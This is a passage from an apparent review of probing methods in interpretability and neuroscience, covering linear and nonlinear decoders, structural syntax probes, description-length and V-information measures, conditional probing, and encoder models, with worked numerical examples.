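Neuroscientists have a different argument for linear decoders. To a first approximation, a neuron adds up the signals it receives, each weighted by the strength of the connection, and fires if the total is large enough. A linear classifier computes the same kind of sum. If a linear decoder can recover a feature from a brain area, a single neuron further along could too, as long as it receives input from enough of the area. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that researchers sometimes call such information "explicit". In Kamitani and Tong's control test, the angle of the stripes was present in the pixels but became explicit only after filters like those of the visual cortex were applied.

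A simple decoder will miss information in more complicated formats. Kriegeskorte and Douglas see this as a strength as well as a weakness, because the decoder's success then gives a clue to the format. They do not insist on strict linearity, and they count some simple nonlinear operations among those a neuron could carry out, such as responding most strongly to patterns close to a stored one.

Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond linear regression*, accept that usability matters but doubt that a linear decoder is a good test of it. Some studies decode from sensors all over the head, but no brain region receives input from everywhere, so in these studies, they write, "the only entity performing readout is the observer". Where a brain region does read out the information, it probably draws on a small share of the neurons and combines their signals nonlinearly, whereas an ordinary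 linear decoder gives some weight to everything the researcher measured. They conclude that a linear decoder can be too limited in how it combines signals and also use too many of them.

Their example of greed is the decoding of stripe angles from the primary visual cortex, or V1. Kamitani and Tong had proposed that their decoder worked because each voxel happens to contain more clusters of neurons that prefer certain angles than clusters that prefer others. But V1 is also laid out as a map of the visual field, and its voxels tend to respond more to stripes that point towards the centre of gaze. A voxel for a spot directly right of centre therefore favours horizontal stripes, and one for a spot directly above favours vertical stripes. A linear decoder can work out the angle from this coarse pattern across the map, without any signal from the clusters. The decoder may therefore rely on a signal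 that the neurons computing angles do not use.

Much of this criticism concerns brain measurements. In a transformer, a researcher records the same numbers that the next component receives, and those components do begin with weighted sums. Each position in the text has a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. A typical layer contains a small multilayer network, and a hidden unit in its simplest version computes

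max(0, w·x + b)

where x is the stream at one position, possibly after rescaling. Up to the last step, this is the formula of a linear decoder, and it draws on all the activations at once. Attention heads, which copy information from one position to another, also start with linear maps. What a head copies passes through linear steps only. To decide where to copy from, it multiplies the activations at two positions together through a table of weights, and then turns the results into proportions. The bilinear decoder of Hewitt and Liang has the same form, so for relations between words it is a closer imitation of a transformer's readout than a linear one.

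Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky point out that most transformations from one layer to the next are nonlinear, which is true of a layer as a whole. Two hidden units in the next layer would be enough to separate the singular and plural pairs in the earlier example, which no linear decoder could separate. A successful linear decoder thus shows that a component could pick up the feature in its first step, but the next layer may still be able to use a feature that a linear decoder fails to find.

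Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, try to explain from this architecture why linear decoders succeed so often. They assume that layers add their outputs to the residual stream and that the same weights apply at every position. They also assume that two kinds of step are linear: the copying done by attention heads, and the model's final step, which turns the stream into a score for every possible next token. Their theorem covers features that meet two conditions. The feature has to take the same value in several different contexts, and a linear map has to be able to recover it from the output of one of the linear steps. For such a feature there is a weight vector w with

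w·h(c) = g(f(c))

for every context c, where h(c) stands for the activations, f(c) is the value of the feature, and g turns each value into a number. Two contexts with the same value must give the same w·h, so their activations can differ only at right angles to w. Saurez and colleagues conclude that the part of the activations that carries the feature lies in one subspace, which is the same for all contexts. For a feature with two values, it is a single line.

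The second condition already assumes that the feature is linearly decodable, so the theorem shows what follows from linear decodability but not which features have it. It also does not cover features that a network uses only through nonlinear steps, such as the matching by which attention heads choose positions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, raise a similar concern about two earlier theories, whose proofs apply only to the last layer, although researchers often probe middle layers.

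An experiment by Saurez and colleagues is more informative than the theorem. They trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, and replaced its linear final step with a multilayer one. The network was about 95% accurate on examples held out from training, but a linear decoder trained on the same activations was only about 20% accurate. The linear decoder did succeed in some runs, where the network happened to arrange the numbers in a circle. When a nonlinear component reads the activations, they need not take a form that a linear decoder can use. Someone who wants to know whether a feature is usable should therefore match the decoder to the component that reads the activations.

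They also built linear decoders without any labelled examples. To detect France, for example, they took the activations for the word "France", subtracted the average for all five country names in the test, and used the result as a weight vector. Applied to the best attention head in Llama 3 8B, these decoders identified the country from phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" 83% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. They cannot have memorised the phrases, because they were built only from the country names. Choosing the best of the model's many heads inflates the 83% figure, and the best head in the much smaller GPT-2 reached only 38%.

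*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) offers an explanation based on the activations instead of the components that read them. It models the activations for a sentence as a sum of parts, each combining a word with its role, such as subject or object. When activations have this form and the roles are sufficiently distinct, a linear map can recover the word in any role. Zhang and McCoy fitted this model to activations for sentences like "the actor will see the chef". It explained over 90% of the variance in activations from models built to produce sentence embeddings, and over 60% in activations from language models. Decoders computed from the fitted model performed about as well as decoders trained in the usual way. All the sentences followed one template, so it is less clear how well the explanation holds for ordinary text.

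### The mapping as a hypothesis

A researcher can also choose a simple decoder to test a specific claim about the activations. For example, a linear decoder tests whether a feature becomes linearly separable in the later layers of a network, which a multilayer decoder does not. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky add that simple forms are more interesting to find, because nobody would expect a highly nonlinear network to produce them automatically.

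In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear decoder to each stage of several image-recognition networks. For ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, a decoder on the raw image was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first of the network's 16 blocks, 76% after the seventh and 31% after the last, rising only once, by one point. Information about the category cannot increase from layer to layer, so the error falls because the network changes the information into a form that a linear decoder can use. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with a printout of the bytes in the image file. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person could not quickly recognise the lion from it.

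Training puts direct pressure for linear separability only on the last layer, so the steady improvement across earlier layers was a discovery. Part of that improvement may come from the larger decoders at later layers. To save memory, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel of a block into one number, so the decoder for the first block had 256 inputs and the one for the last had 2,048. A decoder for the raw image would have had only three. Decoder size can't explain the whole trend, because the error also falls between blocks of the same width, for example from 77% to 51% over the six blocks with 1,024 channels.

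Linear decoders are practical for comparisons like this because their training can't get stuck in a false optimum, so a poor score is unlikely to be an accident of training. Alain and Bengio also used them to diagnose a 128-layer network with a shortcut around its first half. The network learned its task, but the decoders showed that the bypassed layers carried no useful signal.

Researchers can learn from the failure of a hypothesis of this kind. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 study of a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear decoders for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62% to 75% of the time. Linear decoders for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% accuracy. A stone's colour depends on both its owner and whose turn it is, in the same either-or pattern that a linear decoder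 cannot capture in the example with singular and plural pairs. A multilayer decoder could have combined owner and turn to predict colour accurately, and the researchers might never have looked for the better description.

### Syntax trees as distances

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested a more elaborate hypothesis. Linguists describe a sentence as a tree in which each word except the root hangs from the word it depends on. In "The cat chased mice", both "cat" and "mice" depend on "chased", and "The" depends on "cat". The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links between them, which is three for "The" and "mice". Hewitt and Manning asked whether a single linear transformation, B, could turn the activations of any sentence into points whose squared distances equal the distances in its tree:

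d(i, j)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations of the two words. They fitted B by minimising the average gap between the two sides over all pairs of words in the training sentences.

Squaring the distance lets each link have its own dimension. For example, "chased" can go at (0, 0, 0), "cat" at (1, 0, 0), "The" at (1, 1, 0) and "mice" at (0, 0, 1). The squared distance between "The" and "mice" is then 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which matches the three links between them, and the other five pairs also match. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) calls this a Pythagorean embedding. Unsquared distances would not work in general. If three words all attach to the same verb, each pair is two links apart with the verb halfway between, so each word would have to lie directly opposite both of the others, which is impossible.

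To recover a tree, the probe computes every pair's distance and joins all the words using the links with the smallest total. Suppose that it gives these imperfect values:

| Pair | Links in the tree | Squared distance from the probe |
|---|---|---|
| cat, chased | 1 | 0.9 |
| chased, mice | 1 | 1.1 |
| The, cat | 1 | 1.2 |
| The, chased | 2 | 1.9 |
| cat, mice | 2 | 2.3 |
| The, mice | 3 | 2.6 |

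The first three pairs are the closest and connect all four words, so the tree is right even though none of the distances are. On real test sentences, the probe recovered 82.5% of the links from the best layer of BERT-large and 77.0% from ELMo. It recovered only 59.8% from a version of ELMo with an untrained, random layer, and linking each word to its neighbour gives 48.9%. The low score for the untrained version suggests that the probe did not learn to parse by itself. Hewitt and Manning also found that B needed no more than 64 to 128 dimensions, out of 1,024 in BERT-large.

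They expected a deep decoder to recover more links, but this did not matter for their claim that one transformation places every word at the right distance from every other word. That claim is much stricter than the claim that activations contain information about syntax. Researchers have since applied the method to newer models. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) fitted such probes at successive points along the residual stream, and *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) used an extended version that also predicts the type of each link and which of the two words depends on the other.

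White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, questioned why the transformation should be linear. A multilayer probe would have had many more parameters, which would make for an unfair comparison, so they kept B and changed only the distance. The version that worked best used a radial basis function, or RBF:

d² = 2 − 2·exp(−‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² / 2σ²)

where σ is a fixed scale. They tested it on multilingual BERT in six languages, and it recovered more links than the linear probe in all of them. The share rose from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil. White and colleagues inferred that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly. They also noted that the formula resembles the one by which attention heads weigh positions, which would make the RBF probe a better imitation of BERT's own readout.

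The first inference does not follow from the formula, because the RBF distance always grows with the ordinary squared distance and so ranks the pairs of words in the same order. With σ = 1, the six values in the table become 0.72, 0.85, 0.90, 1.23, 1.37 and 1.45, and the recovered tree is the same. An ordinary structural probe with the same B as an RBF probe would always recover the same links. It would also get the same rank correlation between predicted and true distances, the other score that White and colleagues report. The improvement must therefore come from training, which found a better B with the RBF formula.

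White and colleagues suggest that the RBF probe probably does better because its distance never exceeds 2 and hardly changes for words that are already far apart, so training concentrates on close neighbours, the pairs that determine the tree. Their linear probe may also have been at a disadvantage, since their paper defines it with the plain distance, while Hewitt and Manning had found that the squared distance consistently works better. The size of the gain is also uncertain. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, could not reproduce the method from its description and wrote a simpler variant. For the last layer, this variant beat the linear probe by 69.7% to 66.7% on BERT, but only by 60.8% to 60.1% on BERT-large.

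These results strengthen only part of Hewitt and Manning's claim. They show that a linear transformation can bring grammatically linked words close together, and that RBF training found better transformations than the original method had. They add no support for the stricter claim that squared distances match the number of links between every pair of words, because the RBF probe's distances cannot exceed 2. Measured by rank correlation over all pairs, the RBF probe did better than the linear one in three languages and worse in the other three.

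## The case for measuring how hard the decoding is

Researchers usually decide how expressive a decoder may be before they fit it, whether they prefer powerful decoders or simple ones. In 2020 several groups proposed instead measuring how hard the decoding is and reporting that alongside the accuracy. A decoder might learn a feature from 100 examples in one layer but need 10,000 in another, and its final accuracy may not reflect this difference. Lee and colleagues likewise treat decodability as a matter of degree, because the same information can take very different amounts of data or decoder complexity to extract.

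### The cost of sending the labels

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured the difficulty of decoding in bits. In their setup, a sender has the activations and labels for a set of examples, and a receiver has only the activations. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to convey all the labels. If a decoder gives the correct label probability p, the sender can convey that label in −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9 and 3.3 bits for 0.1. A good decoder therefore saves bits, but the receiver needs the same decoder to read the message, so the total has to include the bits needed to convey the decoder.

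Their online code covers that cost without sending any weights:

1. Both sides agree on the decoder's design, starting weights and training procedure, and divide the examples into blocks.
2. The sender conveys the first block of labels at the full price of log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels.
3. Both sides train the decoder on all the labels sent so far. Because they start from the same weights and use the same data, they end up with identical decoders.
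4. The sender uses this decoder's probabilities to convey the next block. Both sides then return to step 3, until no labels are left.

The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ pᵢ(yⱼ | xⱼ)

where t₁ is the size of the first block, pᵢ is the decoder trained on the first i blocks, and j runs over the examples in block i + 1. Nobody has to send anything, since the researcher only adds up what the message would cost.

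Suppose a researcher has 1,000 nouns labelled singular or plural and fits one decoder to layer A and another to layer B. After training on all 1,000 nouns, each decoder gets 95% of new nouns right, with an average loss of 0.30 bits. The online code, with blocks of 125, 125, 250 and 500 labels, could still give very different totals:

| Labels sent | Labels trained on | Bits per label, A | Cost, A | Bits per label, B | Cost, B |
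|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–125 | 0 | 1.00 | 125 | 1.00 | 125 |
| 126–250 | 125 | 0.40 | 50 | 0.96 | 120 |
| 251–500 | 250 | 0.32 | 80 | 0.80 | 200 |
| 501–1,000 | 500 | 0.30 | 150 | 0.50 | 250 |
| Total | | | 405 | | 695 |

Someone who already had the final decoder could send 1,000 labels in about 300 bits. Voita and Titov interpret the remaining bits, 105 for layer A and 395 for layer B, as the bits needed to describe the decoder itself. Layer B's decoder takes more bits because it needed more examples before it predicted well.

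They also tried a variational code, which does send the weights. The two sides agree beforehand on a prior, α, which says how likely each value of a weight is. Training then produces a range of acceptable values for each weight, β, and the total length is

L = KL(β‖α) − E[Σⱼ log₂ p(yⱼ | xⱼ)]

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and E averages over weights drawn from β. A weight that can vary widely without spoiling the predictions is cheap to send because it needs little precision. With the prior that Voita and Titov chose, training also removes units that are not worth their cost, so the researcher can see how large a decoder the task needs. The online code is easier to use, since it only requires training an ordinary decoder several times.

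### Real tags and random tags

Voita and Titov tested both codes on the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang, in which every word has a random part-of-speech tag. They used a decoder with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a design that Hewitt and Liang had found to be unselective. These are the results for ELMo, with online code lengths in thousands of bits:

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
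|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

In layer 0, which represents each word without its context, the decoder was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, yet the random tags took nearly twice as many bits. The difference in accuracy is real, although Voita and Titov regard the accuracy as misleading here. A word's random tag never changes, while its real part of speech can depend on the rest of the sentence, which layer 0 does not contain. The random tags took more bits because the decoder had to learn them more or less word by word, whereas the real ones follow patterns that many words share. The variational code gave a similar result. For layer 1, training cut the decoder's two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

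The code lengths were also more stable than the accuracies. Voita and Titov repeated the test on layer 0 with ten decoders of different sizes. The code was shorter for the real tags with all ten decoders, but accuracy was higher for the random tags with eight of them. When they varied only the random starting weights, layers 1 and 2 sometimes switched order in accuracy (97.48% against 97.31% in one run, 97.38% against 97.48% in another), while their code lengths remained clearly different.

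A second baseline was a version of ELMo with random weights above layer 0. On a larger set of part-of-speech labels, a decoder reached 95.7% accuracy on this randomized network and 97.8% on layer 1 of the trained one. The code lengths differed much more, at 294,000 bits for the randomized network and 192,000 bits for the trained one.

### Accuracy against complexity

Description length combines accuracy and complexity in one number. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) instead trained many decoders on the same activations and plotted each one's accuracy against its complexity. A decoder is Pareto optimal if no other decoder is both simpler and more accurate, and the Pareto-optimal decoders form the frontier.

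Suppose four decoders have complexities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracies of 60%, 75%, 70% and 80%. The decoder at 0.6 is not on the frontier, because the one at 0.5 is simpler and more accurate. To compare networks, Pimentel and colleagues calculate the area under the frontier, which they call the hypervolume. Here it is 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.56. They advise showing the whole curve as well, since a single number doesn't show the trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

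They measured the complexity of linear decoders by rank, the number of independent weighted sums a decoder computes, and by the nuclear norm, which also reflects the size of the weights. For multilayer decoders, they shuffled the labels among all the words in the training set and measured what share of the shuffled labels a decoder could memorise. In a control task, by contrast, each word keeps the same random tag wherever it appears, and the decoder is scored on test sentences.

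The first experiments used two simple tasks in five languages: labelling a word's part of speech, and labelling the grammatical relation between two words already known to be linked. The results for BERT were surprisingly poor. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, linear decoders labelled parts of speech less accurately from BERT than from fastText, or even from vectors that only identified the word, at every level of the nuclear norm. With the simplest decoders, these word-identity vectors worked best in every language. Someone who cared only about simplicity would have to conclude that BERT adds nothing beyond the word's identity.

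Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the tasks being too easy. In English, a lookup table built from the training labels was right 86% of the time for parts of speech and 68% for relations, and decoders that could memorise little did about as well as those that could memorise a lot. They therefore turned to full dependency parsing, in which the decoder must find the word that each word depends on. On this task, more complex decoders were more accurate, and the hypervolume for BERT was well above that for fastText in English (0.57 against 0.40), Finnish (0.51 against 0.38) and Basque (0.45 against 0.35). The gap was small in Turkish, and fastText was slightly ahead in Marathi (0.27 against 0.25). A frontier is thus most informative for features that are hard enough to require a trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

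### Information that computation can create

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built the limits of the decoder into the definition of information. The researcher first chooses a family of decoders, V, such as all linear ones. The information that this family can use is

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

where H_V(Y|X) is the lowest expected loss that any decoder in the family can achieve with the activations, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without them. If V contains every possible function, V-information is the same as mutual information. If it contains only linear predictors of a numerical feature, with normally distributed errors of fixed size, V-information equals R² times the variance of the feature. The definition therefore covers both the most powerful decoder and the linear one.

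Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase when a network processes its input. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which holds as much information in Shannon's sense as the original text. But a reader with limited computing power can use hardly any of that information until someone decrypts the message.

The same thing can happen between two layers. Suppose the first layer has the four activation pairs from the earlier example, two singular and two plural, which no linear decoder can separate. If all four are equally common, a linear decoder can do no better than give every noun a probability of 0.5, so the V-information for linear decoders is 0 bits. Now suppose the next layer has a unit that does what the multilayer probe did in that example, with an activation of 0 for singular nouns and 1 for plural ones. A linear decoder can then tell them apart, and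 the V-information rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information is 1 bit in both layers. This rise in V-information gives a precise meaning to the steady improvement of linear decoders that Alain and Bengio found in ResNet-50.

Unlike mutual information, V-information also depends on the direction of the mapping. Y may be easy to predict from X even when X is very hard to predict from Y, so a decoder and an encoder with equally strict limits can give different amounts of V-information. Another practical advantage is the upper limit that Xu and colleagues prove on the error of an estimate from N examples. For typical families, this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and it is smaller for less expressive families.

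### What a layer adds to a baseline

Researchers often judge a layer by training one decoder on it and another on a baseline, then subtracting the baseline's score from the layer's. The baseline might be the network's input embeddings, which represent each word without its context. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that this can be badly misleading when the layer and the baseline hold different information. Suppose a word's identity gives a decoder 3.0 bits about its part of speech, and a deep layer has discarded the identity but holds 0.4 bits that only the context can provide. The subtraction gives 0.4 − 3.0 = −2.6 bits, which makes the layer look useless.

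In conditional probing, one decoder receives the baseline and the layer's activations together, and the other receives the baseline with zeros in place of the activations. The difference in their losses estimates

I_V(X→Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, X)

where B is the baseline. In the example, this is 3.4 − 3.0 = 0.4 bits, the layer's actual contribution. An encoder can make a similar correction for features that are correlated with one another.

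This method settled a question that Hewitt and Liang had left open: whether ELMo's first layer represents parts of speech better than the second or only identifies words better. With linear decoders and separate comparisons, the first layer led by 0.04 bits (0.20 against 0.16). With conditional probing, it led by 0.02 (0.22 against 0.20), so word identity explains about half of the lead. For grammatical relations, the lead shrank from 0.18 bits to 0.13. In RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, information about parts of speech had seemed to fade in the later layers. Hewitt and colleagues found that only the information already available in the word embeddings faded, while the information from context lasted much deeper into the network. Conditional probing did not change the trend for the names of people and places, or for whether a film review is positive.

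*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) extends the idea by letting the baseline be any set of information that suits the research question, not just another layer of the network. It also adds a ceiling, the best score possible from the full input, so that readers can tell whether a score of 0.6 is close to it.

### Measures for brain models

In *Beyond linear regression*, Ivanova and colleagues argue that neuroscientists should measure how complex their probes are, not just divide them into linear and nonlinear ones. They compare three measures. The number of parameters is the easiest to find, and standard formulas such as the Akaike information criterion subtract a penalty for it. But it is the same for a decoder that uses all 500 of its inputs and one that gives most of them a weight of zero. It also doesn't capture differences in how much decoders of the same size can memorise, as Hewitt and Liang's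 results showed.

Description length can reflect such differences, because a decoder with many zero weights takes fewer bits to describe. However, the researcher needs a scheme for encoding decoders, which amounts to a prior. Sample complexity is the number of training examples a decoder needs to reach a chosen score. Researchers can read it off a learning curve and compare it across all kinds of decoder. It also helps them tell whether a decoder failed because the hypothesis was wrong or because they had too little data, as is common with brain scans. But it does not necessarily reflect expressivity, since a very expressive decoder may learn quickly if its design suits the task.

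Ivanova and colleagues suggest that when two sets of features predict brain activity equally well, the one with the simpler mapping may be the better description. They also suggest that the simpler a feature's decoder is, the more likely later brain areas are to use that feature. Their own example of stripe angles is a reason for caution about the second suggestion, because the angles are easy to decode from a signal that the brain may not use.

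### How far the results depend on the measure

Whoever measures difficulty still has to choose a code, a family of decoders and a number of examples. Pimentel and colleagues object that a researcher can always pick a prior that makes a favoured decoder look simple. The online code needs no prior over the weights, but its length depends on the training procedure and on the order of the examples. Voita and Titov report that their two codes agree, which is true of the large differences. For the smaller ones, their results sometimes conflict:

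| Task | Comparison | Variational code (thousands of bits) | Online code (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling named entities | Layer 1 and layer 2 | 27 and 30 | 27 and 26 |
| Deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing | Layer 2, trained and random | 56.8 and 54.3 | 55 and 65 |

In the second case, the variational code gives a slight advantage to a network whose upper layers are random.

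Measuring difficulty also does not remove the need to choose a family of decoders. Hewitt and colleagues note that description length requires this choice too, and the ten decoders on which Voita and Titov showed it to be stable were all multilayer. V-information depends explicitly on the family. Hewitt and colleagues treat the family as a hypothesis about how the network arranges a feature, which researchers should choose for reasons outside the theory.

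The number of examples can reverse the ranking of two representations. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) compares an unreliable copy of the label with raw data from which a decoder can eventually work out the label exactly. Suppose the copy is wrong 10% of the time, so that encoding a label with it takes 0.47 bits however many labels there are, while encoding a label with the raw data takes 1 bit for each of the first 500 labels and nothing after that. For 1,000 labels the totals are 470 bits with the copy and 500 with the raw data, so the copy seems better. For 2,000 labels they are 940 and 500, so the raw data seems better.

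Whitney and colleagues found such a reversal in the task that Voita and Titov had used. With 461 labels, the code for ELMo's layer 0 was 12% shorter than the one for layer 1. With 474,838 labels, it was 76% longer. They propose fixing a target loss, ε, instead of the number of examples. One of their measures is the sample complexity for that target, and another, the surplus description length, adds up the loss above it:

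surplus = Σₙ max(0, L(n) − ε)

where L(n) is the expected loss after training on n examples. For a target of 0.1, layer 1 needed about 238,000 labels, layer 2 needed about 475,000, and layer 0 had not reached the target when the data ran out. With only 461 labels, these measures report that there is too little data to decide.

The researcher also chooses the target loss. Layer 0 had the shorter code for 461 labels, so its loss must have been lower than layer 1's with some smaller number of labels. If more data never makes a decoder worse, layer 0 reaches some looser target first. Accuracy, description length and sample complexity all summarise the same learning curve, so publishing the curve lets readers check whether a ranking depends on where the researcher stopped.

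Researchers have most visibly adopted description length in recent work, but they don't all calculate it the same way. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) used the online code to look for features of speech sounds in networks that inflect words, and *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) used it to look for information about gender in language models. Both report a "compression" score, but the first divides the length without a decoder by the length with one, and the second does the reverse. Layer A in the table of 1,000 nouns would score 2.5 by one definition and 0.4 by the other. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which studies a network for forecasting time series, updates its decoder after each block with a mixture of new and old examples instead of training it afresh. Code lengths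 can therefore be compared within a study that keeps everything else the same, but rarely between studies.

A long code can also have two quite different causes, since the labels may be hard to learn or simply unpredictable. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, separate the two by subtracting what the final model would still need:

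excess = L − n · (loss of the final model on new examples)

For 1,000 labels assigned by coin toss, the code takes about 1,000 bits and the final model would need about as many for new labels, so the excess is close to zero. For the nouns, the excess is 105 bits in layer A and 395 in layer B, the same number of bits as the decoder takes. Donoway and colleagues developed the measure for fine-tuning, where training changes the language model itself, to tell whether a small amount of training teaches a model a new ability or brings out one it already had.

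## The case for predicting activations from features

Neuroscientists who favour encoders care about how much of the activations a feature accounts for. A decoder's accuracy, description length and V-information instead measure how well researchers can recover the feature from the activations. Suppose grammatical number switches unit A of a layer between −5 and 5, tense switches unit B between −1 and 1, and every combination is equally common. A decoder can identify each feature without error from the sign of its unit. But the variance is 25 in unit A and 1 in unit B, so an encoder would attribute 96% of the layer's variance to number and 4% to tense.

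### One scale for all features

The review *Encoding and decoding in fMRI* (Naselaris, Kay and colleagues, 2011) compares encoders and decoders on five questions about brain regions. According to the review, the two are about equally useful for finding out whether a region holds information about certain features, and which of several regions holds more. Decoders are better for linking brain activity to behaviour, because researchers can compare a decoder's output directly with a person's own answers. Encoders are better for finding out which features a region mainly represents, and only an encoder could give a complete description of a region.

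Encoders are better for comparing features because their scores are all on one scale. A decoder for scene category might be right 80% of the time, while the outputs of a decoder for fine texture might have a correlation of 0.6 with the true values, and these two scores can't be compared. Encoders' scores can be, because they all measure how well the same brain activity is predicted, whatever the features. Naselaris and colleagues give an example from their own laboratory's reanalysis of Kay and colleagues' scans of people looking at photographs. An encoder based on scene categories predicted responses about as well as one based on texture filters, but in different voxels. The filters worked best in early visual areas and the categories at later stages.

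More recent work on vision uses the same design. *Contrastive learning to fine-tune feature extraction models for the visual cortex* (2026) describes a comparison of three feature sets. Simple image statistics predicted activity in the primary visual cortex better than object categories did, but object categories were better for several higher areas.

A more ambitious argument is that an encoder can show when a list of features is complete. Once it predicts everything in a region's activity except the noise, there is no variance left for other features to explain. Researchers who decode one feature perfectly, by contrast, might still be able to decode any number of others from the same activity. In brain scans, noise keeps the highest possible R² below 1, and researchers have to estimate the limit from repeated measurements. A network's activations contain no measurement noise, so the limit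 is 1. If an encoder for a network falls short of that limit, the list of features is incomplete, the mapping is too simple, or there was too little data to fit the mapping.

### With the flow of information

Kriegeskorte and Douglas also argue that encoders have an advantage because they map in the same direction as the brain's processing. Signals travel from the eye to the visual cortex, and an encoder predicts the cortex's responses from a picture. Researchers can therefore build a theory of what the cortex computes into an encoder and test the theory by its predictions. A decoder that goes from brain activity back to the picture reverses this processing, so it can reveal what information is present but can't model how the brain produced it. Decoders that predict a person's behaviour are an exception, because behaviour follows from brain activity.

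This argument is weaker for artificial networks. Kriegeskorte and Douglas want an encoder to start from the raw stimulus, as Kay and colleagues' encoder did by computing its filter outputs from the photograph. An encoder for BERT that starts from part-of-speech labels uses an input that BERT never receives. Researchers also do not need a model of how the activations arise, because they already have the network's exact calculation. They lack a short description of the result in terms that people understand, and an encoder can provide one even if it does not imitate the calculation.

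Encoders also have a practical advantage, which is that they are easy to turn into decoders. Bayes' theorem gives

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) · p(y)

where p(x | y) comes from the encoder and p(y) is how common each value of the feature is. In the made-up layer with the nouns "river" and "lamps", the encoder predicted an activation of 1.5 in unit A for singular nouns and 4.5 for plural ones, with a typical error of 0.5. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an activation of 2.9 means that the noun is singular with a probability of 0.77 when both kinds are equally common, and 0.45 when only one noun in five is singular. Going from a decoder to an encoder is much harder in practice, as Naselaris and colleagues point out, because it requires finding all the features that could have produced a given pattern of activity. They recommend fitting encoders first and deriving decoders from them.

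### Reading a story in the scanner

*Simultaneously Uncovering the Patterns of Brain Regions Involved in Different Story Reading Subprocesses* (Wehbe, Murphy and colleagues, 2014) shows what encoders can compare and where the comparison becomes difficult. Eight people in an fMRI scanner read a chapter of a Harry Potter novel, with its 5,000 words shown one at a time for half a second each. The researchers described every word by 195 features, including its length, its part of speech, its meaning, the character it referred to and whether it was part of dialogue.

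The scanner took an image every two seconds, so they summed the features over four words at a time. Blood flow lags behind neural activity, so they predicted each image from the features at the four preceding time points. This gave every voxel 780 weights, which they fitted by ridge regression on 90% of the chapter. They then tested the encoder on 40-second passages from the rest. For each passage, they compared the real scans with the encoder's predictions for that passage and for another chosen at random. The prediction for the correct passage was closer 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

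To find out which features predicted activity in which brain areas, Wehbe and colleagues repeated the test using one type of feature and one small cube of neighbouring voxels at a time. Word length predicted activity in the visual cortex, as expected. Dialogue did so in many language regions, and also in a right-hemisphere area that other studies associate with thinking about other people's minds. Syntax predicted activity over a wider area than word meaning did, including parts of the right hemisphere where the researchers had not expected it to.

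Syntax and word meaning both predicted activity in many regions of the temporal lobes. Wehbe and colleagues could not tell whether these regions process something common to grammar and meaning, or whether the two feature sets overlap. Nouns and verbs differ in meaning as well as in grammar, so an encoder given only one set can predict activity that depends on the other. The researchers also warn that comparing types of feature on one measure is somewhat arbitrary, because their statistical properties differ. A fair comparison therefore requires not only a common scale but also a way to separate features that vary together.

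### Splitting the explained variance

They can do this by fitting the encoder several times with different features. A linear encoder predicts the activation of unit k as

x̂ₖ = bₖ + Σⱼ wₖⱼ yⱼ

where yⱼ is the value of feature j, wₖⱼ is its weight for that unit, and bₖ is a constant. As before, a single R² can cover all the units of a layer. Suppose the results for a layer of a language model are:

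| Features given to the encoder | R² |
|---|---|
| Syntax and word identity | 0.60 |
| Word identity only | 0.55 |
| Syntax only | 0.35 |

The unique contribution of a feature set is the explained variance that the encoder loses without it:

words: 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25

syntax: 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05

The remaining 0.30 is shared, meaning that either set of features can explain it. Someone who tested only syntax would report that it explains 35% of the variance, although word identity could account for all but 5 of those 35 points. The shared 30 points might come from either set, and no regression on these data can divide them, so the result doesn't prove that the network represents words and not syntax. To separate the two, researchers would need sentences in which the same words play different grammatical roles, so that the two sets vary more independently.

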